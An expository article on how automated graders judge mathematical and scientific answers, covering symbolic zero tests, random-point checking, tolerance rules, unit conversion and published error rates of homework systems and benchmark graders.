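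STACK's documentation advises authors to add a numerical test when they know the answer is a number. That works for Cardano's expression, whose cube roots are about 2.73205 and 0.73205. It isn't a proof, though, because some unequal numbers are extremely close. Van der Hoeven (2001), in *Zero-testing, witness conjectures and differential diophantine approximation*, calls such cases "high precision fraud". One of his examples is e raised to the power π√(163/9), which exceeds 640,320 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the two agree to 15 significant digits. Extra digits settle that case but not every case. In an example from *Calcium*, exp(−e^(−e^N)) is never equal to 1, but with N = 10 a program would need more than 9,500 decimal places to detect the difference. Van der Hoeven conjectures that a nonzero number can't be that small unless its expression is long or contains very large or very small parts.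 If he is right, a program could work out in advance how many digits are enough.

### When simplification takes too long

A decidable test may still take too long to be useful. Multiplying out (x − a)¹⁰⁰ gives 101 terms, and a product of 20 brackets such as (a + b)(c + d)(e + f)…, all with different letters, expands to more than a million. A grader that runs during an exam or a training run has a time limit, and if checking a correct answer takes longer than that, the answer goes ungraded.

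STACK avoids expansion for this reason. Its AlgEquiv test tries to factor the difference and then checks whether any factor is zero, which usually works well. But factoring can also make an expression bigger. One example in the documentation is x¹⁰⁵ − 1, which has two terms but splits into eight factors, one of which has 33 terms. Using the multiple-angle rules to rewrite sin(100k) in terms of sin k and cos k also produces a very long formula.

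Authors can turn off factoring or trigonometric expansion for a question that keeps timing out. According to the documentation, this makes the test weaker. Some replies that previously got no verdict will now get a correct one, but the simplifier may stop short of 0 on others that it used to prove equal. An author who knows the likely answers can judge which setting will fail on fewer replies. A grader working through thousands of unfamiliar questions has no one to adjust the settings for each question.

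### Checking at random points

Expressions that are hard to simplify are often easy to evaluate. Once x and a are numbers, computing (x − a)¹⁰⁰ takes one subtraction and a few multiplications. The homework system WeBWorK compares formulas by evaluating them at random values of their variables. It accepts a student's answer if the values match those of the reference answer at every point, to within a tolerance. WeBWorK's *Answer Checkers and the Context* shows settings with five test points and each variable between −2 and 2.

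The program needs no list of identities to recognize equivalent answers. In *WeBWorK*, its developers Gage and Pizer give the example of a student who is asked to find an antiderivative and answers sin(x³)/3 + cos²x + sin²x. WeBWorK accepts this because cos²x + sin²x is always 1 and an antiderivative may include any constant. (Their abstract prints the function to integrate as x² sin(x³), but the answer fits x² cos(x³).) An option in the formula checker allows an answer to differ from the reference by a constant.

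In slides for a talk, Bradford and colleagues summarised WeBWorK's definition of correctness as "if it's true at five points it's true". Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2010), in a paper with the same title as the talk, called this method "unreasonably effective" for a wide range of calculus and pre-calculus problems. For polynomials, a theorem explains why it works.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that a nonzero polynomial f of degree d is 0 at a random point. If the value of each variable is chosen independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, this probability is at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S (*Simple generators of rational function fields*, 2026).

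With one variable, this restates the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With two variables, there can be infinitely many roots (xy is zero along two lines), so the argument needs another step. We can write f in powers of y, with yᵏ the highest. The coefficient of yᵏ is a nonzero polynomial in x of degree at most d − k, so a random x makes it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient isn't zero, what remains is a polynomial in y of degree k, which has at most k roots, so a random y is one of them with probability at most k/|S|. These two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the step for each additional variable gives the same bound for any number of variables.

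Suppose the reference answer is (x + 1)² and a student forgets the square and answers x + 1. The difference is (x + 1)² − (x + 1) = x(x + 1), which is zero only at 0 and −1. If the grader draws x at random from the 1,000 integers between −500 and 499, it picks one of those two values with probability 0.002. With five independent draws, the wrong answer passes only if every draw is 0 or −1, which has probability 0.002⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In exact arithmetic, a correct answer always passes, because the difference is zero at every point.

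Several people found versions of the lemma independently. In *The curious history of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) suggests "Schwartz-Zippel-DeMillo-Lipton Lemma" as another name. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (2015) traces the case of finite number systems to Øystein Ore in 1922.

The probability in the lemma comes from the grader's draw, which must happen after the answer is fixed and without the answerer's knowledge. Some homework systems don't do this. WebAssign's *Default Values and Tolerance for Symbolic Evaluation* describes a check at the same three values every time: 0.123456789012, 0.345678901234 and 0.890123456789. Anyone who knows them can make a wrong answer that passes by adding (x − 0.123456789012)(x − 0.345678901234)(x − 0.890123456789) to a correct one. An honest student is unlikely to do this by accident, but using too few points is a risk even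 with honest students. LON-CAPA, another homework system, lets authors test 2x² + 4 only at x = 2 but warns that a student could get lucky. The wrong answer 6x would pass, for example, because both expressions equal 12 at that point.

### Why the bound stops at polynomials

The lemma depends on a polynomial having few roots, but other functions can have any number. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every integer. If the grader in the last example drew its points from the 1,000 integers, it would accept (x + 1)² + sin(πx) however many points it used.

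Drawing decimals instead of integers fixes that example but not the general problem. If the reference answer is |x| and a student answers x, the two agree wherever x is positive. Five points drawn uniformly at random from −2 to 2 will all be positive with probability 1/32, or about 3%, compared with the 3 in 10¹⁴ for a polynomial. If the program draws new points for each submission, a student who submits the same wrong answer 20 times has a 47% chance of getting it accepted. And |x − 3| equals 3 − x everywhere between −2 and 2, so no number of points from that range will distinguish them. Tolerance can also cause false positives, since two unequal functions may be very close over the whole range.

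The two approaches therefore work best together. A grader can reject a reply if the two expressions clearly differ in value at a single point, provided that both are defined there and rounding can't explain the gap. It can accept the reply if the difference between the expressions simplifies to 0. Only pairs that agree at every point tested but whose difference doesn't simplify to 0 remain in doubt, and the grader could report those separately instead of guessing.

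### Domains and branches

Two expressions are algebraically equivalent if they are equal wherever both have a value, so x/x is equivalent to 1 even though x/x has no value at 0. This is convenient for most exam questions, because students often cancel common factors. When STACK's *Equivalence assessment* checks a student's working line by line, it tracks where each expression is defined but accepts steps that enlarge the domain without flagging them.

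But the definition isn't transitive. Over the real numbers, (√x)² is defined only when x ≥ 0, where it equals both x and |x|. So |x| is equivalent to (√x)², and (√x)² is equivalent to x, but |x| is not equivalent to x. If the reference answer is (√x)², both |x| and x pass. To get an equivalence relation, the author has to fix a domain in advance and compare all answers on it.

By default, WeBWorK replaces random test points where the reference answer is undefined. WeBWorK's *Formula (MathObject Class)* describes a setting that keeps these points and requires the student's answer to be undefined there too. To distinguish x/x from 1, a problem author would have to turn on this setting and also specify 0 as a test point, because a random draw would almost never land on it. The same page recommends setting both positive and negative test points when the reference answer is ln|x|, so that ln x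 is marked wrong.

Square roots cause a related problem. Every positive number has two square roots, and √ stands for the positive one, a choice called a branch. So √(x²) is x for positive x and −x for negative x. In *Not Correctly Checking the Function*, a thread on the WeBWorK forum, Aubrey asked why the program had rejected a student who correctly simplified a function containing 2√(t²) before differentiating it. Davide Cervone suspected that the student had replaced √(t²) with t. The derivative of 2√(t²) is 2 for positive t but −2 for negative t, so that replacement would have made the student's answer wrong for negative t. Aubrey had already realised, in a follow-up to his own question, that he should have restricted either t to positive values or the exponent under the root to odd numbers. The program had applied the mathematics correctly, but to a domain he had not meant to ask about.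 WebAssign's three default values are all positive, so a check at those points would have accepted the student's answer.

Branches can also make the verdict on a correct answer change from one submission to the next. Bentley Garrett reported on the MAA forum that WeBWorK sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same answer, 1/(cos³x − 3 sin x cos²x)^(1/3), when he submitted it repeatedly. The stored reference answer was the equivalent 1/(cos x · (1 − 3 tan x)^(1/3)). A reply pointed out that computers often calculate a power such as a^(1/3) using the logarithm of a, which fails when a is negative.

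That explanation fits the numbers. Suppose the program treats the cube root of a negative number as undefined and draws x from −2 to 2. Between π/2 and 2, the number under the cube root is positive in the reference answer but negative in the reply, because cos x has changed sign. This stretch makes up about 18% of the range where the reference answer is defined. Five random points would all miss it about 36% of the time, so the program would accept the correct reply in roughly one attempt in three.

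Garrett's other problem contained the square root of 8eᵗ − 8e + 1, which is negative for about three-quarters of the values between −2 and 2, so WeBWorK sometimes reported that it couldn't generate enough valid points. The remedy for both problems was to choose a range where the formulas are defined. For √(x² − 4), which is undefined for x strictly between −2 and 2, WeBWorK's *Formula Test Points* lists five points by hand: −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4.

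In some questions, the variables depend on each other. If x² + y² = 1, the slope of the curve is −x/y. A student may also write xy/(x² − 1), which is correct because x² − 1 equals −y² on the circle. The two formulas give different values away from the circle, so a grader that picks x and y independently rejects the second one. A contributor to *WeBWorK debugging*, a discussion group, had seen students lose marks this way and began testing at x = cos t, y = sin t for a random t. Every such point lies on the circle. A symbolic zero test also fails on this pair unless someone supplies the equation of the curve.

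### Equations, sets, inequalities and systems

Subtraction makes sense for expressions, but many answers are other kinds of object, and each kind needs its own test.

**Equations.** y = 2x + 1 and 2y = 4x + 2 describe the same line. Moving everything to the left gives y − 2x − 1 and 2y − 4x − 2. Their difference is not zero, so STACK divides them instead. If the ratio simplifies to a plain number (here 1/2), the equations have the same roots and the test accepts, without having to solve either equation. The test counts repeated roots, so it rejects (x − 1)² = 0 as a match for x − 1 = 0. Their ratio is x − 1, which still contains x. The test would also reject x² + 2 = 0 as a match for x² + 1 = 0, although neither has a real solution.

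The ratio can reveal a root that a student has gained or lost. A student might multiply both sides of a = cx³/x by x to get ax = cx³. The new equation is also true whenever x = 0, and the ratio is 1/x, so the test rejects it. Setting Maxima to assume that x is positive makes no difference, because the program doesn't solve the equations and so has no roots to discard. Lambda Feedback's *CompareExpressions*, a grader built on SymPy, also has a separate rule for equations.

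**Sets.** STACK tries to write each set in a canonical form and then compares the results as text, so it runs into the same problems as string comparison. For example, it treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, although both contain the same number. The Maxima function radcan puts both into the same form, and question authors can apply it themselves. STACK doesn't run it automatically because on other answers it would multiply out large powers and stall the system. A grader could instead run a zero test on every possible pair of elements, which takes up to 100 tests for two sets of ten.

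**Inequalities.** STACK converts an inequality into the set of real numbers that satisfy it, so equivalent inequalities match however the student arranged them. The conversion discards the variable's name, so a > 1 matches x > 1. If the name matters, the question author has to add a stricter test of the text.

**Systems of equations.** A single ratio can't compare two systems, because a student can combine the equations in any number of ways. For polynomial equations, STACK's SysEquiv test compares the ideals that the two systems generate. Moving all terms to the left turns the system {x + y = 3, x − y = 1} into the polynomials x + y − 3 and x − y − 1. The ideal is the set of all polynomials that one can make by multiplying each of these by any polynomial and adding the results. If two systems generate the same ideal, then each equation in one follows from the equations in the other, so the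 systems have the same solutions.

An ideal contains infinitely many polynomials, but a finite set called a Gröbner basis describes it. Once the program fixes an order for the terms, each ideal has exactly one fully reduced Gröbner basis. In the example, adding the two polynomials gives 2x − 4 and subtracting them gives 2y − 2, so the reduced basis is {x − 2, y − 1}. The system {x = 2, y = 1} has the same basis, so the test accepts it. For a single polynomial equation, comparing ideals is equivalent to the ratio test, because two polynomials generate the same ideal exactly when one is a nonzero constant times the other.

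Systems with equal ideals always have the same solutions, but the converse is false. The simplest example is x = 0 and x² = 0, which have the same solution but different ideals, so the test counts them as different. The test also accepts an answer that just repeats the original equations unsolved, since they generate the same ideal as the solution.

Extra variables cause the opposite error. In an example from STACK, a journey covers 90 units of distance, and the reference answer is the pair 90 = vt and 90 = (v + 5)(t − 1/4). A student who writes d = 90, d = vt and d = (v + 5)(t − 1/4) has set up the same problem, but the test rejects the answer because d appears in only one system. The question author can prevent this by including a helper function that substitutes 90 for d first.

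## The same quantity: rounding, tolerance and units

A zero test determines whether two expressions have exactly the same value, but many numerical answers in science are approximate. A student who rounds an intermediate result, or takes gravity as 9.8 instead of 9.81, may get an answer slightly different from the reference. The grader then needs a rule for how close an answer must be. If the answer is a physical quantity, the grader also has to compare numbers written in different units.

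### Three rules for "close enough"

Let r be the reference answer, a the given answer and t the tolerance.

- Absolute tolerance: accept a if |a − r| ≤ t.
- Relative tolerance: accept a if |a − r| ≤ t|r|.
- Agreement to n significant figures: accept a if a and r give the same result when rounded to n figures. To round a number x this way, take the nearest multiple of 10^(k−n+1), where 10ᵏ is the largest power of ten that does not exceed |x|.

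With t = 0.05 and a reference answer of 250, the absolute rule accepts answers from 249.95 to 250.05, and the relative rule accepts answers from 237.5 to 262.5. STACK's *Numerical answer tests* gives 0.05 as the default for both rules, so an author who picks the wrong rule here gets a range 250 times too narrow or too wide.

Relative tolerance works for quantities of any size except zero. If r = 0, t|r| is 0, and the grader rejects a computed force of 0.0000001 newtons on an object at rest. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of 105 physics scenes, therefore adds a small absolute tolerance to its relative tolerance of 5%. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also uses 5%, but switches to an absolute tolerance of 0.05 when the reference answer is zero. This absolute tolerance makes the verdict depend on the unit.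 If the grader compares lengths in metres, an error of 4 centimetres passes and one of 6 centimetres fails, whether the question is about a river or a grain of sand.

The relative rule is also asymmetric, because it measures the gap against the reference answer. With a 5% tolerance, 95 matches a reference answer of 100, but 100 does not match a reference answer of 95, since 5% of 95 is 4.75. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains a model on olympiad physics questions, avoids this in one of its checks by dividing the gap by the larger of the two numbers.

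Rounding to a fixed number of significant figures is a stricter test for some numbers than for others. Rounding to two significant figures allows an error of about 0.05 near both 1.0 and 9.9, which is 5% of 1.0 but only 0.5% of 9.9.

A teacher may also care how many significant figures the student gave. The number 100 could have one, two or three, because its zeros may be meaningful digits or may only mark the scale. STACK offers a strict test, under which 100 has exactly one significant figure and a student must write 1.00 × 10² to show three, and a liberal test, which accepts 100 whether the teacher requires one, two or three. Both tests must use the characters the student typed, before any normalisation, because STACK's algebra program can drop trailing zeros and turn 12.30 into 12.3.

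The liberal test gives odd results around powers of ten. When the reference answer is 10 to two figures, it accepts 9.6, 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9, which are all within half a unit of the last figure in 10. But it rejects 10.1, which is closer to 10 than 9.6 is, because 10.1 has three figures. STACK's developers concede that this may make the default setting less useful, but they consider it too late to change.

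### Why closeness is not transitive

Tolerance breaks transitivity, as the earlier example with 0.5 and 0.500016 showed, and making the tolerance smaller doesn't help. A transitive rule that accepts every pair of numbers closer than some fixed distance must accept every pair of numbers, because a chain of small enough steps connects any number to any other.

The grade can therefore depend on exactly which number the question writer stores. Suppose the exact answer is 1.0149, the writer stores 1.01, and the tolerance is 0.01. A student who answers 1.024 is within 0.01 of the exact answer but fails, while a student who answers 1.001 is further off and passes. The writer can avoid this by storing more digits than the question asks for.

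A grader can keep equivalence transitive by rounding both numbers and comparing the results, as STACK's test for decimal places does. But some close numbers then count as different. For example, 1.0049 rounds to 1.00 and 1.0051 rounds to 1.01, although they differ by only 0.0002.

### The off-by-one threshold

Relative tolerance causes false positives when the answer is a large whole number. One of the graders in Xin's audit uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which allows an error of 1 when the reference answer is at least 10,000. So it rejects 10,000 when the reference answer is 9,999, but accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000.

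The audit's results fit this calculation exactly. The grader rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to questions with reference answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer. The grader's overall false-positive rate was 16.0%, but that figure only reflects how many large numbers the test contained. The rate would be zero on a dataset of small integers and could reach 100% on a dataset of populations.

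A grader with relative tolerance t accepts an error of k if the reference answer is at least k/t. An answer that is off by one therefore passes at a 1% tolerance when the reference answer is 100 or more, and at 5% when it is 20 or more. If the correct answer is the year 1945, a 5% tolerance accepts any year from 1848 to 2042.

Tolerance allows for rounding, so it isn't needed when the answer is a count of objects or a year. But requiring an exact match for every integer reference answer would be too strict, because 12,000 could be the number of seats in a stadium or a rounded speed in metres per second. *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in materials science, sets the rule separately for each check. Of its 1,191 checks, 696 test whether a number is within a tolerance or beyond a bound, and 105 require an exact match for answers such as counts, signs and category labels.

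### How much precision the question asks for

The expressions 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π differ by about 0.0016, or 0.04%. A grader with a tolerance of 1% treats them as equal, while one with a tolerance of 0.01% does not. Either verdict can be right, depending on the problem. *AutoVerifier* points out that the two are not equivalent in an exact calculation but may be in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π.

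The same difficulty arises inside formulas. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) lists answers that existing graders misjudge. In one case, the reference answer is −10⁹α/(2ω ln 3) and the model's reply is −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω. The exact coefficient is about 4.551 × 10⁸, so the reply is 0.13% off. A symbolic zero test can never accept a rounded coefficient. Comparing the two formulas at random points would work if the tolerance is wider than 0.13%.

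A question can specify which numbers are acceptable by asking for an exact value or three significant figures, or by telling students to use 3.14 for π. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, has 17 question templates that prescribe the rounding. For those, its grader accepts only the prescribed digits, even if another number is within the usual tolerance. STACK can reject an answer with the wrong number of figures before marking it, so the student can correct it first.

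If the question gives no precision, the benchmark's developer has to choose a tolerance. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) bases its tolerances on the mistakes the grader should catch. It covers ten types of medical physics calculation and lists 97 mistakes a physicist could plausibly make in them. Its relative tolerances are 0.5% for calibrating a radiotherapy beam, 2% for radioactive decay and for one type of internal radiation treatment, and 1% for the rest. In one worked example, the answer is a machine setting that determines how much radiation a patient receives. Leaving out a correction for distance makes the result 3.0% too high, so the 1% tolerance catches the mistake.

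A 5% tolerance would have accepted that answer. The mistake is realistic, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 calculations of this kind. The size of the error varies with the type of beam, but a benchmark with a wide tolerance could mark many such answers correct even though the model consistently gets the method wrong.

The 5% tolerance in the environmental-science benchmark has a different justification. Regrading the same answers with other tolerances showed that small changes around 5% have little effect on the scores. This is good evidence that few answers to those questions fall near the boundary, but it doesn't show that every answer within 5% used the right method.

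### From numbers to quantities

A physical quantity is a number together with a unit, so a grader needs four steps to compare two of them:

1. Split each answer into a number and a unit.
2. Work out each unit's dimension, meaning the powers of length, mass, time and other base quantities that it contains. Speed, for example, is length divided by time. If the dimensions differ, reject the answer.
3. Multiply each number by its unit's conversion factor, so that both are in base units.
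4. Compare the two numbers, within a tolerance.

Hours and minutes both have the dimension of time, and their conversion factors are 3,600 and 60 seconds. So 3 hours and 180 minutes both become 10,800 seconds, and the grader accepts them as equal. The method also handles units that are hard to recognise at a glance. A test case in STACK's *UnitsRelative* compares 1.1 Mg/10⁶ with 1.2 kN·ns/(mm·Hz). Both are masses, of 0.0011 and 0.0012 kilograms, and they match at the test's 15% tolerance.

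Reading the unit can be harder than converting it. A student who types "mhz" could mean megahertz or millihertz, which differ by a factor of a billion. According to its *Scientific Units* documentation, STACK suggests both and lets the student choose. It also rejects sums such as 9.4 m − 53 cm, because an answer must be one number multiplied by one unit. A homework system can ask for the answer again before marking it, but a benchmark normally has to grade whatever the model wrote.

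Here is how two simple methods judge some difficult pairs. One deletes the units and compares the numbers. The other follows the four steps and treats °C as a temperature scale whose zero is 273.15 kelvin.

| Pair | Units deleted | Units converted | Same quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, 180 minutes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| 90°, π/2 | rejects | accepts | yes, as angles |
| 10%, 0.1 | rejects | accepts | yes, as proportions |
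| 10 cm, 10 m | accepts | rejects | no |
| 10 °C, 10 K (temperatures) | accepts | rejects | no |
| 10 °C, 10 K (temperature differences) | accepts | rejects | yes |
| 5 N·m of torque, 5 J of energy | accepts | accepts | no |

Angles and percentages have no dimension, so the grader can treat the degree sign as a factor of π/180 and the per cent sign as a factor of 1/100. A missing sign can make an answer ambiguous. For example, a student who answers "0.1" to "What percentage?" may mean 10% or 0.1%.

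**Temperatures.** Most unit conversions only need multiplication, but converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin means adding 273.15, so 95 °C is 368.15 K. A temperature difference keeps the same number, because one degree Celsius is the same size as one kelvin, so a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K. The grader has to tell from the question whether an answer is a temperature or a difference, because the unit can be the same for both.

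The offset also changes the size of a relative tolerance. Five per cent of a length is the same length in any unit, but 5% of 95 °C is 4.75 degrees, and 5% of the same temperature in kelvin, 368.15 K, is about 18.4 degrees. A grader that converts to kelvin before applying the 5% tolerance would accept 77 °C when the reference answer is 95 °C.

**Torque and energy.** A newton-metre of torque and a joule of energy both reduce to kg·m²/s², although torque is a turning force, which is a different quantity from energy. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), which checks the steps of a model's scientific reasoning, compares dimensions with Pint, a Python library for units. It treats joules as interchangeable with kg·m²/s², so its dimension check can't distinguish torque from energy. The paper acknowledges that its checks guarantee correct execution but not scientific correctness.

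To separate such quantities, a grader needs to store each unit's dimension and the kind of quantity it measures. Nusrat does this for the gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose. Both are joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert adjusts it for biological harm. The distinction matters most when the question doesn't specify the kind of quantity. If the question asks for a torque, though, and the student writes "5 J" instead of "5 N·m", the number is right and the unit may be a notation slip or a sign of confusion.

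Zero metres and zero seconds are different quantities, but an algebra program simplifies both 0 × m and 0 × s to plain 0. STACK avoids this by storing the number and the unit separately. In its test cases, STACK accepts 0 km/s when the reference answer is 0 m/s, and rejects 0 m.

An absolute tolerance has a unit, and STACK requires the question author to write it in the same unit as the reference answer. In a test case from STACK's *UnitsAbsolute*, the reference answer is −123 kJ, the student answers −123,000 J, and the tolerance is 5 J. The two answers are equal, but the student gets no marks because the tolerance is not in kJ. The student sees a message that reports an internal error and suggests asking the teacher.

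### Dropped and missing units

Deleting units is convenient in pure mathematics, where "10 cm" and "10" usually come from the same solution. For physical quantities, it causes both false positives and false negatives. Math-Verify, which strips units, lets 10 cm match 10 m, although they differ by a factor of 100, and would reject 1,000 cm as a match for 10 m. The paper on the PHYSICS dataset gives a real example of such a false negative, in which existing graders failed to match a model's answer of 600 nm to the reference answer of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m.

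Answers with no unit are harder to judge. Suppose the reference answer is 16 km and the reply is "16". If the question was "How many kilometres?", the reply is complete. If it was "How far?", the grader can't tell whether the reply means 16 kilometres, 16 metres or 16 miles.

STACK requires a unit whenever the reference answer has one, and treats a reply without one as invalid input. If such a reply still reaches the units test, STACK gives it no marks and shows the message "Your answer must have units." If the reference answer has no unit, as with pH, STACK refuses a reply that includes one.

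*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It presents a language model that grades scientific answers and is instructed to accept any numerically correct answer without a unit, such as 16 for 16 km. *AutoVerifier* takes a middle course and accepts a bare 6.79 for a torque of 6.79 N·m only because the question asked for newton-metres.

The middle course makes the most sense, because it accepts a bare number only when it can be read in only one way. Sometimes a model leaves out the unit because it was told to. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected model responses for testing graders, and they instructed the models to leave the unit out of the boxed answer. A strict grader that looked only inside the box would have marked those models down for following instructions.

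### Homework systems and science benchmarks

According to STACK's documentation, the author of a question with units decides whether the number of significant figures matters, how accurate the number has to be, and whether to convert units. The "Units" family of tests converts compatible units, while the "UnitsStrict" family accepts only the exact unit in the reference answer but records whether a conversion would have worked. Pearson's *Numeric values with units of measurement* describes similar choices for Mastering courses, where authors can require an exact match of units and adjust the tolerance or the number of significant figures.

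Strict units make sense when the lesson is about units. A student who has to convert 3 hours to minutes shouldn't get the mark for answering "3 hours". Benchmarks usually test whether the model can find the quantity at all, so most of their graders convert units freely or pay little attention to them:

| Grader | Numerical rule | Units |
|---|---|---|
| STACK | set by the author of each question | converts them or requires an exact match |
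| Nusrat | 0.5%, 1% or 2%, depending on the calculation | converts them, and separates gray from sievert |
| Environmental-science benchmark | 5%, or an absolute 0.05 at zero | converts them if both answers state a unit |
| *EngTrace* | allows for the last digit written, up to 1% of the target | allows a conversion factor whatever unit the answer states |
| *Physics-R1* | 1% | gives a small bonus for recognisable units |

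Nusrat's grader comes closest to testing units the way a homework system does. The model is prompted to give a value and a unit together in a box, and the grader rejects ranges and lists of alternatives, so a model can't pass by giving several answers at once.

*EngTrace* is much more lenient. Engineers often state a force in kilonewtons when the reference answer is in newtons, so the grader tries the conversion factor whatever unit the answer gives. "5 N" would therefore match a reference answer of 5 kN. The grader also ignores minus signs, because engineers follow different conventions about which direction is negative. This avoids rejecting correct answers that use a different convention, but it also accepts a wrong sign when the direction is part of the answer. The environmental-science benchmark handles sign conventions more precisely by storing several accepted values for the questions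 that need them.

*Physics-R1* uses units in a training reward. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the program adds 0.15 if it finds units in the solution and SymPy recognises all of them. It doesn't compare those units with the reference answer, so a solution can earn the bonus with the wrong units. There are also small bonuses for a boxed answer and readable fractions, but the total can't exceed 1. A correct answer usually reaches that limit without the units bonus, so the bonus mostly raises the reward for wrong answers.

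### How often graders misjudge quantities

Published error rates for graders usually don't separate differences in units from other differences in form. Gupta and Joshi cite a recall of 35% to 58% for rule-based graders on general-science questions, well below the same graders' recall in mathematics. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 47% for Math-Verify on one such dataset, so it rejected more than half of the correct answers. Units probably account for part of the drop, but science answers also include names, phrases and chemical formulas, and neither source separates their effects.

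*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) measures the effect of units alone on a related task, checking whether a summary correctly reports the numbers in a scientific sentence. Zhang trained a small language model for this task, and it recognised 96.7% of correct summaries. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when Zhang converted quantities in 181 correct summaries to other units, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K or 0.5 mol/L to 500 mmol/L, because the model had learned to recognise matching text much better than matching quantities.

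Adding converted quantities to the training data raised accuracy on the restated summaries to 98.2%. The same code generated both the training and test examples, so the result shows that the model learned those particular conversions. It may not do as well with units that weren't in its training data.

Zhang also built a rule-based checker that extracts quantities with one program and converts them with Pint, but it didn't solve the problem either. Its F1 score for detecting unit errors, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62, compared with 0.92 for the trained model and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.7. Pint's conversions are reliable, but they only help if the checker finds the right quantities in the two sentences and pairs them correctly.

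Zheng and colleagues tested graders on their benchmark, SCI-VerifyBench, which has 2,500 human-labeled answers from five subject areas. Each area has 350 real model responses and 150 rewritten versions of reference answers. One physics answer, a distance of 7.16 mm, also appears as 0.00716 m and 7160 μm. Models produced the rewrites from loose instructions, and one sample prompt wrongly gives "ice bath" as a restatement of 80 °C, so the human labels were essential.

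Every grader in the comparison did worst on physics:

| Grader | Physics | Mathematics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 55.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 67.6% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 79.6% | 87.6% | 86.3% |

About half of the answers in the benchmark are correct, so guessing would score about 50%. On the rewritten answers, GPT-5 scored below 50% in mathematics and physics. But Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in these subjects mainly to algebra, such as factoring and series expansions, and don't report a separate figure for unit conversions. They also selected answers on which five language models disagreed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary answers.

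Zheng and colleagues' own grader, SCI-Verifier, is a language model trained to reason briefly about whether two answers match. It has no calculator or conversion tool. General models have since caught up with it. In *AutoVerifier*'s tests, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 86.8% on SCI-VerifyBench with an ordinary grading prompt, while Math-Verify scored 60.3%.

CoSineVerifier can run Python code or call a unit converter before it gives a verdict. Feng and colleagues trained it first on examples of correct tool use and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage rewarded correct verdicts, added half a point if the grader had used a tool, and took off half a point for a wrong verdict reached without one. This stage raised the accuracy of tool-assisted verdicts from 76.9% to 90.0%.

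On SCI-VerifyBench, CoSineVerifier scored 89.7%, the model it was built from scored 82.4%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. Part of the gain over the base model came from training, since a version of the same size without tools scored 85.9%. CoSineVerifier's lead of about 3 points over SCI-Verifier is less certain, because the two teams ran the benchmark differently. Qwen3-8B scored 74.5% in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 83.9% in Feng and colleagues' tests, a much larger gap than the one between the two graders.

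Under CoSineVerifier's instructions, numbers also match if they agree after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 matches 32/11. This works badly for small quantities. Both 0.004 m and 0.001 m round to 0.00, so they would match, but the same lengths written as 4 mm and 1 mm would not.

A unit converter can correctly convert the wrong number, as in one example from Feng and colleagues. The question asks for an energy level of a molecule, the reference answer is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole, and the reply is −7.00 kJ/mol. CoSineVerifier sent the converter 7.0, without the minus sign, and got 4.37 × 10²². Because this was about 20% below the reference answer, CoSineVerifier correctly rejected the reply. Had the reply been −8.78 kJ/mol, the same mistake would have produced a match, and the grader could have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

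## When correct and equivalent come apart

A grader that could always tell whether two answers are equal would still grade some answers wrongly. If a question says to expand (x + 1)², a student can copy (x + 1)², which equals the reference answer but doesn't answer the question. When a question has several solutions, a student can give a correct one that doesn't equal the reference answer. And if the reference answer is wrong, the grader will reject every correct reply.

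### Equal to the reference answer, but not an answer

In their 2009 slides, Bradford and colleagues listed typical replies to "differentiate sin²(2x)" with the mark each should get:

| Reply | Equal to the derivative? | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sin 2x cos 2x | yes | 1 |
| 2 sin 4x | yes | 1 |
| 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x | yes | 0.8 |
| 2 sin 2x cos 2x + 2 sin 2x cos 2x | yes | 0.8 |
| d/dx sin²(2x) | yes | 0 |
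| 2 sin 2x cos 2x | no | 0.7 |
| x/4 − sin(4x)/8 | no | 0 |

The fifth reply only repeats the question, but an algebra program that evaluates the derivative would find the reply equal to the reference answer and give it full marks. The sixth reply is wrong by a factor of 2 but earns 0.7, presumably because the student showed some knowledge of how to differentiate.

To explain such marks, Bradford and colleagues treat an algebra program as a set of rewriting rules and sort the rules by their role in the lesson:

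- Underlying rules are ones that students may apply or ignore, such as ab = ba.
- Venial rules are ones that students ought to have applied but that aren't the point of the lesson. In a calculus lesson, these include doing the arithmetic, collecting like terms and writing x¹ as x.
- Fatal rules are the subject of the lesson. Here they are the rules for differentiating a power and a sine.

The mark depends on which rules the grader needs to turn the reply into the reference answer. A reply that needs only underlying rules is correct. One that also needs venial rules is partially correct, so 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x loses a little for the undone multiplication. A reply that needs a fatal rule, such as d/dx sin²(2x), is unfinished and gets no marks, even though it equals the reference answer. If even the fatal rules can't turn the reply into the reference answer, it is mathematically wrong. The grader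 can then try "buggy" rules, such as (x + y)ⁿ = xⁿ + yⁿ, to find the likely mistake.

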